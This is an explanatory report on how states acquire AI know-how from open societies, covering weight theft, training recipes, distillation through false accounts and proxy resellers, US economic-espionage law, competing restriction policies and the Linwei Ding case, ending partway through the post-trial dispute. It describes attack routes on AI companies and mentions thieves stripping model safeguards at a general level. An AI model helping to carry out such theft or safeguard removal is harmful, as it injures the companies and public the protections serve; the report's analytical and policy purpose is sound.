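# How states acquire AI research from open societies, and whether restrictions slow them

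## What can be taken, and by which routes

Governments and the firms they back obtain know-how, software, data and computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) from other countries by many lawful and unlawful means. The source is usually an open society, above all the United States, where universities admit foreign students, scientists publish much of what they find, and companies sell to most customers who can pay. But the handful of companies that build today's most capable systems, called frontier models, keep a growing part of their methods secret. Most of these companies are American.

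Open societies have tried to limit the flow of AI research to rivals with rules on exports, visas, research grants and chips. Whether these rules slow a rival, and whether they are worth their drawbacks, depends first on what the rival can take, what it can do with what it takes, and how long that stays useful.

### Six things worth acquiring

Most of the rivalry concerns large language models, programs that produce text and computer code. A company trains such a model by running enormous amounts of text through it on thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the text well. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

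Stolen weights therefore bring the fastest benefit. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the American research institute RAND, point out that someone who steals a frontier model's weights can run the model, adapt it to particular jobs and profit from it without doing any research. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that make companies careful would not constrain the thief.

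Stolen model weights also lose value quickly. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) values them at the training cost they save the thief. For a model of fixed ability, that cost falls to about a quarter each year as algorithms and chips improve. Weights that would have saved a thief $100 million are worth $25 million a year later and about $6 million the year after that. Ord considers a future in which companies stop enlarging their training runs and spend the extra computing on each answer instead. The newest weights would then stop becoming more valuable to steal, and a thief who wanted to use the model at scale would still have to pay far more to run it than it cost to train. If training runs keep growing, each new model is worth more to steal than the last, though weights already stolen still lose value. Valuing weights by their training cost also understates their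 worth to a state that has enough chips to run a model but could not train one at any price.

Training code is the software that spreads a model across thousands of chips, feeds it data and restarts the run when a machine fails. It copies as easily as any other file, but to use it, its holder also needs data, a large cluster of chips like those the engineers wrote it for, and people who can work out why it breaks. A complete custom pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider a modest natural protection, since nobody can memorize that much. The code becomes outdated as chips and model designs change.

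The training recipe is much smaller and can be worth more. It consists of the choices that make a training run succeed, such as which data to use, in what order and with which settings, and the knowledge of which promising ideas fail. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study it as part of a broader category, algorithmic insights, which also includes model designs and cheaper ways of running a finished model. Some insights fit in a few sentences. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

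Someone who obtains a recipe must still train a model with it, which takes chips, data and skilled engineers, or sell it to someone who can. The recipe can then improve every model they train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make its answers more useful. They say a rival that obtained the technique before it was published could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. A recipe also saves failed attempts. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model used about $5.6 million of computing. It noted that this excluded earlier research and trial experiments, which a laboratory can skip if it has someone else's recipe.

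How long the advantage lasts depends on how soon the method becomes obsolete and how soon somebody else discovers it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the range at weeks to years. They also cite measurements of language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. On that trend, a laboratory whose methods are one year behind needs about three times the chips for the same result. Part of any method is also never written down. Engineers learn from experience what a failing run looks like, and this tacit knowledge travels only with them.

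Anyone can collect public web pages, so the data worth taking is what a company has cleaned, bought or commissioned, such as licensed archives, problems written by specialists and people's ratings of answers. Good data is scarce enough to tempt large firms into piracy. Ord cites court documents in which Meta's team decided to train its Llama 3 model on LibGen, an illegal repository of copyrighted books, because it could not otherwise match OpenAI's GPT-4. Anyone with chips and training code can use a dataset immediately and reuse it for later models. Books and checked mathematical proofs lose value slowly, while answers collected from a model lose most of their value once a better model appears.

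Designs for chips, and for the clusters that join them, usually take the longest to become useful. In January 2026 a jury found that Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, had taken secrets of this kind (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). The espionage counts were thrown out that August. The secrets covered Google's custom AI chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. That software is useful to anyone who already owns a cluster, but a chip design is useful only to someone with access to a factory that can make the chip, and by the time production starts the original owner may already have a newer generation.

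The sixth asset is access to a running model or rented chips. A customer can get it within minutes with only money and an identity the provider accepts, and loses it when the provider closes the account. But the customer keeps anything already produced. A renter can train a model on the chips and keep its weights, and a user can save a strong model's answers and train a weaker model on them, a method called distillation.

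### Five routes, and where each crosses a legal line

The easiest route is reading what is published. Papers, public code and open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are lawful to use within their licences. US export rules exempt fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results the researchers intend to share broadly and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons. The exemption does not cover a company's secret methods. Reading yields less than it once did because, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes, more of the important methods now go unpublished for commercial reasons. Outsiders can still infer some of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that test results and response times partly reveal a model's design, and that competitors easily noticed and reproduced the idea of reasoning models,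 which work through a problem step by step before answering.

People take tacit knowledge with them when they move. An engineer who changes employers, or a graduate who goes home, breaks no law by taking their skill and experience, and several governments run talent programmes that pay researchers abroad to return or to work part-time for institutions at home. An employment contract can forbid the disclosure of particular secrets, and copying secret files before leaving can be a crime. US export law also covers some transfers within the country. If an employer or university releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's country and may require a licence. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or to anything that counts as fundamental research.

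A third route is ordinary business. Unless a specific rule forbids it, a foreign firm can legally license software, buy datasets, rent computing, pay for a joint laboratory or take a stake in a start-up. The best known of those rules is the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that nobody may send controlled goods, software or technology to without a licence. A listed firm may still read published papers, but a supplier who knowingly ships it controlled chips through a front company commits an export offence, even if the invoices are in order.

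Customers can also query a model at scale and train their own models on the answers. Major developers' terms of use forbid this when the purpose is to build a competitor, which makes it a breach of contract. US agencies described it that way when they accused six Chinese firms of such campaigns in September 2026, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Whether it is also a crime is less clear and may depend on how the customer got the account.

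Covert theft is criminal on any reading, and it needs an intruder or an insider. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, places insiders among the most significant risks to both weights and company secrets. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five levels of security to match five classes of attacker. The most capable class has up to $1 billion to spend and the equivalent of a thousand specialists working for years. According to Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it lists 38 distinct ways to steal weights.

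Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to obtain insights. The 20 experts they consulted rated approaches through people, including staff who talk too freely, as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. These ratings are judgements rather than a tally of incidents. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic sit at or just below the third of the five security levels. Daily Sabah, in *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, attributes this to two people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify it.

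### The two American offences

US criminal law on this subject rests on the idea of a trade secret. The U.S. Code (2021) defines this as business, scientific, technical or engineering information of any type, in any form. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. Weights, code, recipes and chip designs can all qualify, but a published method cannot.

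The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences that cover nearly the same acts: stealing a trade secret, copying or sending it without authorization, receiving it knowing it was stolen, and attempting or conspiring to do any of these. The offences differ in what the prosecutor must prove about purpose.

| | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) |
|---|---|---|
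| Who is to benefit | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent | Anyone other than the owner |
| What the defendant must intend or know | That the offence will benefit that government, instrumentality or agent | Intent to turn the secret to another's economic benefit, and intent or knowledge that the offence will injure the owner |
| Link to commerce | None | The secret relates to a product or service in, or meant for, interstate or foreign commerce |
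| Longest prison term per count | 15 years | 10 years |

Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021), an organisation can be fined $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater, and that value includes the research costs it avoided. The benefit to the foreign government need not be economic. The ordinary offence, in the U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets*, defines benefit more narrowly but does not have to involve a foreign state. It requires several layers of intent, and the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2016) concludes that these would seem to rule out convicting anyone who acquired a secret inadvertently.

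The heavier charge, economic espionage, requires proof of a link to a state. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, lists that link first among the elements the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt. Under the U.S. Code, a company counts as a "foreign instrumentality" only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates it. A prosecutor can therefore have clear evidence that a defendant committed theft and had plans for a company in Shanghai, and still be unable to prove economic espionage.

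### Who is acting, and for whom

The actors range from state agencies to private firms. Intelligence services and the hackers who work for them are the most direct arm of the state. In August 2025, CISA, the US cyber security agency, and its partners warned of a sustained Chinese state-sponsored effort to gain long-term access to critical infrastructure networks around the world. State laboratories and firms that depend on state money may buy or hire openly and pass on what they learn. A private firm may also copy a competitor for its own profit, while its government benefits or deliberately avoids asking about it. Some individuals take secrets first and look for a patron afterwards.

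It is hard to tell whether a state directed an acquisition or a company acted on its own, and better forensic work only partly helps. Resellers and false identities hide where a request came from. Even when investigators trace it to a company, they still have to show who gave the order, if anyone did. State investment doesn't prove state direction, since a company partly owned by a state fund may make its own decisions. A national plan that names AI as a priority gives every firm in the country a motive to acquire research, whether or not an official tells it to. Evidence that would settle the matter, such as an intercepted message, is the kind that intelligence agencies are least willing to publish.

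Accounts of the copying of American models differ on how far the Chinese state is involved. In April 2026 the White House accused foreign actors of the copying. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) calls the accused "China-backed" in one place and mostly "China-based" in another, though "China-backed" is a much larger claim. The agencies' September advisory was more careful. Defense One quotes its finding as "likely with Chinese government awareness", while CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. Awareness, encouragement and direction each need separate proof. The distinction may hardly affect whether a country catches up, since a private firm's gain adds to national strength either way. But it matters a great deal for the choice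 of response, because a lawsuit or a closed account can deal with a firm but does little against an intelligence service.

### What the public record leaves out

Everything known about theft comes from cases that someone detected and chose to disclose. The record therefore overrepresents careless thieves, such as employees who upload files to personal accounts, and may miss a competent intelligence service that copied the same files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Given that bias, the finding is weak evidence that no weights were stolen, and the damage from any theft is probably unknown.

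The people who disclose cases also have interests of their own. AI companies compete with the firms they accuse, prosecutors publicise charges and convictions, and security agencies have budgets and powers to defend. Yusuf Mahmood, in written testimony to a House committee on China in April 2026, said Chinese AI companies and "state-backed operatives" were using increasingly aggressive methods, while urging the government to act. Accused parties have interests too. The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said Beijing attaches importance to intellectual property, according to TechRadar. Interested parties can still be right, and a company's own logs may be the best evidence that exists, but an accusation isn't established until an outsider has checked it.

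China appears most often in the record, partly because it has the largest AI industry outside the United States and partly because American investigators focus on it most. Russia, North Korea and Iran appear less often, mostly in cases only loosely related to AI. Microsoft blamed Russian foreign intelligence for a breach of its corporate email that it disclosed in January 2024. US prosecutors have charged North Koreans with taking remote technology jobs under false identities, and in 2018 they charged nine Iranians over intrusions at well over a hundred American universities. Open societies also spy. In 2014, The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden that describe how the US National Security Agency broke into the servers of the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei.

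## Three views on how much to restrict

People who accept most of this record still disagree about what to do. Some want the United States and its allies to close as many routes as they can, including lawful ones. Others think an open country stays ahead by working faster, and that closing routes would slow it more than it would slow its rivals. A third group would guard a few secrets much more closely than companies do now and leave nearly everything else open.

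### Restrict broadly

Supporters of broad restriction believe that China acquires foreign technology through an organised national effort. The state sets priorities, and firms, universities and intelligence services pursue them by any means open to them. Most of those means are lawful, so catching thieves leaves most of the flow alone, and acquisitions that look harmless one at a time add up. Hannas, Mulvenon and Puglisi examined this effort in their book *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013), and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party titled its April 2026 report on AI *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*. Even opponents of broad restriction accept part of this view. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, judged in *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) that China's efforts to collect information and gain influence in American universities are "probably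 the largest and best organized" of any country's.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes the case for AI models in particular. CNAS, a Washington research institute, takes no policy positions, so the argument is that of the authors, Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum. They write that US export controls have left Chinese developers short of computing power. They say the developers and the Chinese Communist Party have responded by smuggling chips, renting foreign computers remotely, making chips at home, and using industrial espionage and what the paper calls adversarial distillation.

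The paper defines this as extracting a model's abilities at scale, through unauthorized access to US systems, to develop models for a foreign adversary or anyone under its jurisdiction or direction. Because every company in China is under Chinese jurisdiction, the definition covers a private firm that copies for its own profit, even without proof that the state ordered the copying.

Remler and Hayum worry most that the gains build on each other. A developer typically trains a new model on good worked solutions, then sets it hard problems and rewards it for solving them. With better worked solutions, the model solves more of the hard problems and so learns from harder examples. The improved model can then write better training data for its successor. A Chinese developer that takes its worked solutions from a stronger American model gains more in every round. It can also use the American model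 to clean its data and grade its own model's answers, all on American chips. Other Chinese developers can then distil freely from the resulting model.

They also think time is short, because AI systems are starting to do part of AI research. MiniMax, one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused of distillation, already claims that its M2.7 model helped in its own training. If models speed up research, each month of lead is worth more. If the leader's progress doubles in speed, a laboratory that stays six months behind will be twice as far behind in ability. Anything the follower copies also speeds up its own research.

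On this account, the Chinese state also benefits. Remler and Hayum cite a report that Unit 61716 of the Chinese army, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, worked with a Chinese firm on a system that uses DeepSeek's AI. They expect that Chinese models as good at hacking as the best American ones would make intrusions into American infrastructure faster and harder to detect.

The weak point is the evidence for how much this copying has helped. Remler and Hayum concede that nobody can measure it directly. An analyst would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied answers, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outsider has. They instead infer the benefit from the fact that capable companies in a fierce market keep distilling, which would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it did not help. But distillation can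 be worthwhile for a company and still explain little of its progress. Their other evidence consists of remarks by Chinese engineers, limited measurements by the research institute Epoch AI in which distillation raised scores on particular tests, and the scarcity in China of companies that sell expert-made training data.

They want the Commerce Department to put transfer stations, which are proxy services that resell access to a model and hide where requests come from, on the Entity List. The House committee found that two large transfer stations send traffic over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, which Chinese law obliges to cooperate with the security services. They also want the president to declare a national emergency, forbid Americans to sell model access to named Chinese developers, and impose full financial sanctions if the copying continues. They would strengthen the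 existing controls on chips, since a developer needs chips to turn copied answers into a model.

None of these proposals covers scientific publication or foreign students, but other supporters of restriction have proposed limits in those areas. In November 2019, the staff of a Senate subcommittee that had investigated Chinese talent programmes proposed "additional, limited restrictions" on government-funded fundamental research, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

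### Stay open

The opposing case took its modern form during the Cold War. In the early 1980s, some American officials wanted tighter controls on scientific communication because they feared it was helping the Soviet military. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The National Academies published the study as *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), known as the Corson report.

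The panel agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology and that a significant part of the transfer had damaged national security. It looked closely at cases in which the United States had lost technology critical to its security, but nobody could show it a documented case that resulted directly from open scientific communication. It was confident that more of the significant losses came from legal equipment purchases, espionage, illegal trade and resale through other countries.

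The National Academies panel proposed what it called "security by accomplishment" as the alternative to "security through secrecy". Scientists who can read and criticise each other's work catch errors sooner and find useful methods in unrelated fields. Controls that keep a result from foreigners also slow the Americans who need it, and the best students may avoid a subject they cannot discuss freely. The harm would be greatest in the fields with the most military value, because those are the ones a government would control. As its main example, the panel credited the free circulation of information about transistors in the early 1950s with giving the United States its great lead in electronics and computing. Apart from security, the panel also valued openness as a condition of free speech and an informed electorate.

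The panel knew that Soviet scientists would read the same papers. It accepted the risk because American industry could turn findings into products faster, Soviet weapons designers were conservative, and Soviet secrecy kept new science from reaching them. This part of the argument is weaker against a rival that is good at using what it reads. In 2019, JASON described China as a world leader in AI and noted that it had overtaken the United States in the number of AI publications, though not necessarily in their quality. But if more of the world's good ideas now come from China, a country also loses more by cutting itself off.

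The panel also doubted that controls could keep a secret for long. The United States had a monopoly on only a fraction of technology, and others eventually make the same discoveries. The most important fact about a technology is often that it works. Once the atomic bomb was used, every government knew that a bomb was possible, and trained physicists could guess much of the rest. Reasoning models spread in much the same way.

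In September 1985 President Reagan turned the panel's main conclusion into policy. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), or NSDD-189, says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded research, the funding agency must classify the work, and it must consider this before awarding the grant. Agencies may not restrict unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, soon warned that the directive contained a loophole. The exception for statutes does leave room for export-control law, and more than thirty years later JASON found that export rules still seemed to conflict with the directive's principles.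 Officials reaffirmed the directive in 2001 and 2010.

By 2019 the worry had shifted to Chinese talent programmes and to researchers who hid their foreign posts. The National Science Foundation asked JASON whether the government should control some areas of fundamental research. After studying open and classified evidence, JASON concluded that the problem was real and seemed to be growing, but that its scale was "poorly defined". It rejected new controls as neither feasible nor desirable. AI spans biology, chemistry, physics, engineering and the social sciences, so nobody can define what falls within it.

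JASON's other reason was talent. Between 1995 and 2015, the number of full-time graduate students in computer science rose from 8,627 to 12,539 among Americans and from 7,883 to 45,970 among foreigners. As of 2015, about 70 percent of foreign doctoral graduates in computer science and mathematics had stayed for ten years or more. By these figures, the United States gains far more talent than it loses. But JASON saw signs that the balance was shifting, as Chinese institutions raised their pay and stricter American visa rules deterred students.

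JASON recommended disclosure instead of controls. Researchers would have to declare their foreign posts, contracts and reporting duties, and universities would treat concealment as seriously as faked data. According to the American Institute of Physics, JASON also suggested a "catechism" of questions for scientists, universities and funders to ask before they enter an international project.

All three documents defend openness in research that scientists intend to publish. NSDD-189 excludes proprietary research from its definition, and the methods behind frontier models are now mostly proprietary. So someone can agree with all three documents and still want OpenAI to restrict access to its model weights.

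### Guard a few things closely

The third view is based on exceptions the Corson panel allowed. Its National Academies report separates published science from know-how, the practical skill of making something work. A published result rarely has a direct military use, but know-how can be very valuable in design and production. The panel called the series of steps that turns a scientific principle into a product a "recipe". Visitors learn a recipe by working for a long time beside people who know it, and seldom from a paper or a short conversation. The panel had microelectronics in mind, but the description also fits the training of a large AI model.

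The panel recommended no restrictions on any university research unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

1. It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
2. It has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves techniques of production.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
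4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or any friendly country that could also be a source has controls as secure as the American ones.

The National Academies panel gave examples of research that did not meet all four of its criteria for restriction. Work on monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that bind to a single target, was moving fast but was not expected to bring a military advance. Aerodynamics had clear military uses but was too mature to give the Soviet Union a quick gain. If a project met all four criteria but did not warrant classification, the panel would allow only mild measures. The government could bar citizens of named countries from taking part in the project, but not from entering the building or attending lectures. It could also ask to see manuscripts and have 60 days to seek changes, but the university would keep the right to publish.

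Toner (2026) takes a similar approach to AI companies in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Helen Toner heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She calls models the companies' "crown jewels" and says unpublished methods, training data and chip designs also need protection. She concludes from incidents at OpenAI, Google and the data supplier Mercor that thieves are already after all of these inputs.

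Toner thinks distillation gives Chinese developers some help by letting them speed up or skip parts of their own training. But they cannot use it to steal a whole model, and she considers it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She therefore warns Congress against measures aimed at distillation alone, which could make American products harder to sell or divert staff from looking for Chinese cyberattacks. She prefers steps that help against several threats at once, such as better cybersecurity and more intelligence sharing between government and companies. She also wants the Justice Department to assure companies that they can warn each other of attacks without breaking competition law. Remler and Hayum of CNAS ask for much the same assurance, so the two camps' proposals partly overlap.

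Toner wants personnel security to be "a scalpel" instead of "a sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures". Companies would vet and monitor the few employees with access to the most sensitive secrets, and the law would make clear that this is allowed. She wants companies to disclose what their models can do in tests, what goals they train them to pursue and how much of their own research AI already performs, rather than become more secretive in general. Little of this information would help a rival build a model. Like the CNAS paper, she takes seriously the possibility that AI will speed up AI research, but she concludes, among other things, that governments and the public need to be able to see it happening.

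A narrow policy lets guards, investigators and lawyers concentrate on a few targets, and most researchers never notice it. JASON describes the same principle as "high walls" around "narrowly defined areas". But it is hard to choose the areas in time. The transformer's attention mechanism was one idea among many before anyone had built on it, and a committee probably would not have picked it out. A narrow policy protects weights more reliably than ideas, because everyone can see in advance which file is valuable.

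### The Corson criteria applied to AI

The panel wrote its criteria with university research and the Soviet Union in mind, but they also work as a rough test for AI today, with China in the Soviet Union's place. The first criterion exempts very little AI research from restriction, since new ideas in AI can reach a product within months. Whether a piece of research qualifies for restriction therefore depends mostly on the other three criteria.

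The panel would not restrict a preprint, a paper that researchers post online before peer review, that described a cheaper way to train a language model. The method has civilian and military uses and concerns production, so it arguably meets the second criterion. It probably fails the third, because a rival's army gains nothing until someone has built a model with the method and found a military use for it. It certainly fails the fourth once the preprint is online, since anyone can read it, and it fails even before then if Chinese laboratories are close to the same result.

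An unpublished training recipe comes closer to meeting the panel's criteria. It is a production technique in the panel's sense, so it meets the second criterion. Whether it meets the third depends on whether the rival has the chips and engineers to use it, and on how much a better general-purpose model would help its armed forces. The fourth is hard to judge from outside, because the owner stops being the only source once somebody else discovers the recipe, and a rival that has discovered it may not say so. A recipe can therefore qualify for a time, but a permanent control would eventually cover common knowledge.

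The case for restriction is strongest for the weights of a frontier model. If the model can find and exploit flaws in software, it has a direct military use, and a rival with enough chips could use it immediately. The weights also meet the fourth criterion as long as no equally capable model is available for download and China doesn't already have one. Once a rival releases a model that is as good, the old weights no longer qualify, so controls on weights would need expiry dates.

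A model's answers fit the criteria badly. A single answer, such as a corrected program or a summary of a contract, has no military significance. Several million answers chosen to train a competitor might meet the second criterion, because they are an ingredient in production. CNAS and Toner disagree about whether they meet the third, and the fourth depends on whether models outside the United States give answers of the same quality. The criteria are for assessing a piece of technology by itself, but any harm here comes from how many harmless answers one customer collects and what the customer uses them for. A useful rule would have to be based on the customer and the volume of answers instead of the content of each one.

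The panel's criteria also cover only military gains. Copying that takes customers from an American company would not justify controls, however large the loss. People who think industrial strength determines military strength in the long run will find the criteria too narrow.

### The reply from China

Chinese critics reject both the accusations and the remedies. *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), an essay from Fudan University in Shanghai, notes that researchers have used distillation openly since 2015 and that Anthropic itself calls it a widely used and legitimate training method. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early chatbots, learned from the output of OpenAI's models. The essay objects that Americans call this theft when Chinese companies do it. It also notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to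 settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books.

The charge of hypocrisy has some merit, but the cases being compared are not equivalent. Toner notes that people in the field largely accept distillation by outside researchers who are not building a commercial competitor, and Alpaca and Vicuna came from universities. The Fudan University essay also claims that American companies distil Chinese models. Its example is Cursor, an American coding tool whose Composer 2 model was built on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. But Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, and building on released weights is different from collecting answers through false accounts. The essay mentions the false-account allegation without disputing it.

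Its second argument is about motive. American companies spend enormous sums training a frontier model, and that investment looks foolish if a competitor gets similar abilities cheaply. The essay argues that the companies therefore went to the government for protection, and the government saw a chance to hold back a rival. It points to two days in April 2026 when a House committee approved a bill against distillers, the Senate held a hearing on Chinese theft, and the White House issued its memorandum. It says that "security concerns are increasingly being instrumentalized and rules are being used to constrain rivals". The same events would also fit a government responding to a real problem.

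In the third and most substantial argument, Fudan University's essay maintains that distillation can bring a model close to its teacher on particular tasks but cannot supply the network's design or the engineering that makes it cheap to run. It cites DeepSeek's attention mechanisms, which cut the cost of handling long texts, as original Chinese work. Toner agrees that Chinese scientists are "genuinely innovative" and that policy that assumes otherwise would be a mistake.

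The essay concedes that distillation can be a shortcut. It predicts that American countermeasures will raise developers' costs and leave them short of good synthetic data for a while, then push them to innovate more themselves. Wang Xiang, another researcher at Fudan, is less comfortable with the shortcut. CNAS quotes him as writing that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

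### The questions of fact

Remler and Hayum of CNAS read China's lack of a training-data industry as a sign that its developers depend on answers from American models, which suggests that blocking those answers would hurt them. The blog Interconnected, whose writer visited most of China's leading AI laboratories in 2026, describes the same gap but expects blocking to cause only "a temporary setback". The three developers that Anthropic accused are independent companies with little data of their own, while laboratories inside Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi can draw on their parent companies. Interconnected also argues that a data industry is easy to build once there is demand.

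This is one visitor's opinion, but outsiders could test it. If it is right and American companies manage to block distillation, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax should lose ground to Alibaba's and ByteDance's models, then recover as they find other data. If Chinese models of every kind fell behind and stayed there, the evidence would favor the CNAS authors.

The harms of restriction are harder to observe, because nobody can count the students who never applied or the projects that researchers dropped. The three views differ on four main questions of fact.

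| Question | Restrict broadly | Stay open | Guard a few things closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much do rivals take? | A great deal, by many routes at once. The campaigns that companies detect are only part of it (CNAS). | A great deal overall, but open science accounted for little of the serious loss in 1982 (National Academies). The scale in universities was still unclear in 2019 (JASON). | Enough to show that companies are vulnerable. Which secrets they lose matters more than how many (Toner). |
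| Does it explain the rival's progress? | In large part, because copied gains build on each other, though nobody can measure them directly. | Less than the rival's own research and its ability to put findings to use. | Only in part. Distillation is unlikely to be the main factor. |
| Do restrictions slow the rival? | Yes, if they reach resellers and chips as well as the developers. | Not for long, because rivals have other sources and make the same discoveries. | Yes for weights, and for a time for recipes. The effect on distillation is uncertain. |
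| What do restrictions cost? | Less than losing the lead, if the rules spare legitimate users. | Slower science and fewer talented immigrants, with the most harm in the fields that matter most. | Little if they stay narrow, but a great deal if they burden ordinary customers or drive foreign researchers away. |

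## What insiders and intruders have taken

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, provides the most detailed public account of how AI secrets were taken from a leading company. He copied more than a thousand internal files while planning a start-up in China. A San Francisco jury spent eleven days hearing the evidence against him and his lawyers' response. For most other thefts, the public has only the claims of the victim or a prosecutor.

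### What Ding took and how it came to light

Ding, a Chinese citizen, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019. He became a permanent resident in 2021, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, so Google did not need a licence under the deemed-export rule to show him its designs. His job was to write software that made graphics chips (GPUs) run machine learning faster in Google's data centres.

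In May 2022 a Google engineer began copying internal documents to a personal cloud account, and he continued for about a year. Prosecutors first counted about 500 files and later more than 1,000. By the hearings after the trial, their count was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that prosecutors claimed only 105 of these contained trade secrets. Those 105 documents are probably the "more than two thousand pages" that the Department of Justice announced after the verdict.

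The secrets fell into seven categories and covered the network card, the cluster software, Google's GPU systems and its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). All of this is hardware and software for training and running models. The jury's findings did not concern any model's weights.

Within weeks of the first upload, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. Dark Reading's *Google Engineer Steals AI Trade Secrets for Chinese Companies* reports that Rongshu offered him $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. He spent the winter of 2022 to 2023 in China, where he met investors for Rongshu, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told Google about neither company. One Zhisuan document described Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according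 to the indictment, which Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes.

In November 2023 Ding presented Zhisuan in Beijing at an investors' day held by the start-up incubator MiraclePlus. The Wire China (2026), whose reporter attended the trial, describes the pitch as his attempt to become an entrepreneur. Prosecutors said that while he was away, a former intern scanned his badge at Google's offices to make him appear to be at work. Google learned of the presentation and locked him out of its network. In December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own computer.

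Ding's uploads had ended months before Google acted, and his own advertising exposed him. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree".

Late in 2023 Ding also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. He wrote that he would help China reach "computing power infrastructure capabilities that are on par with the international level". The Department of Justice says the trial evidence showed that he also meant to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and custom chips. In March 2024 prosecutors charged him only with theft. In February 2025 they raised the theft counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage based on his dealings with the Chinese state. Each category of secret was the subject of one theft count and one espionage count.

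### Why the espionage convictions fell

Ding's lawyers first tried to have the espionage charges dismissed, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft and that Ding had never passed the secrets to anyone. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the statute requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and that the benefit to a foreign government can be reputational, strategic or tactical. He let the charges stand partly because a Zhisuan memo discussed selling the company's services to public universities and city governments.

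Even then, he called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state "as opposed to benefiting himself" through an opportunity the state offered. At a hearing in April 2025, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

In January 2026, the jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. His lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial, and the argument was mostly about timing. The intent or knowledge that makes a theft economic espionage must exist when the thief takes the secret. Ding's uploads ended in spring 2023, but the evidence of his interest in state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards.

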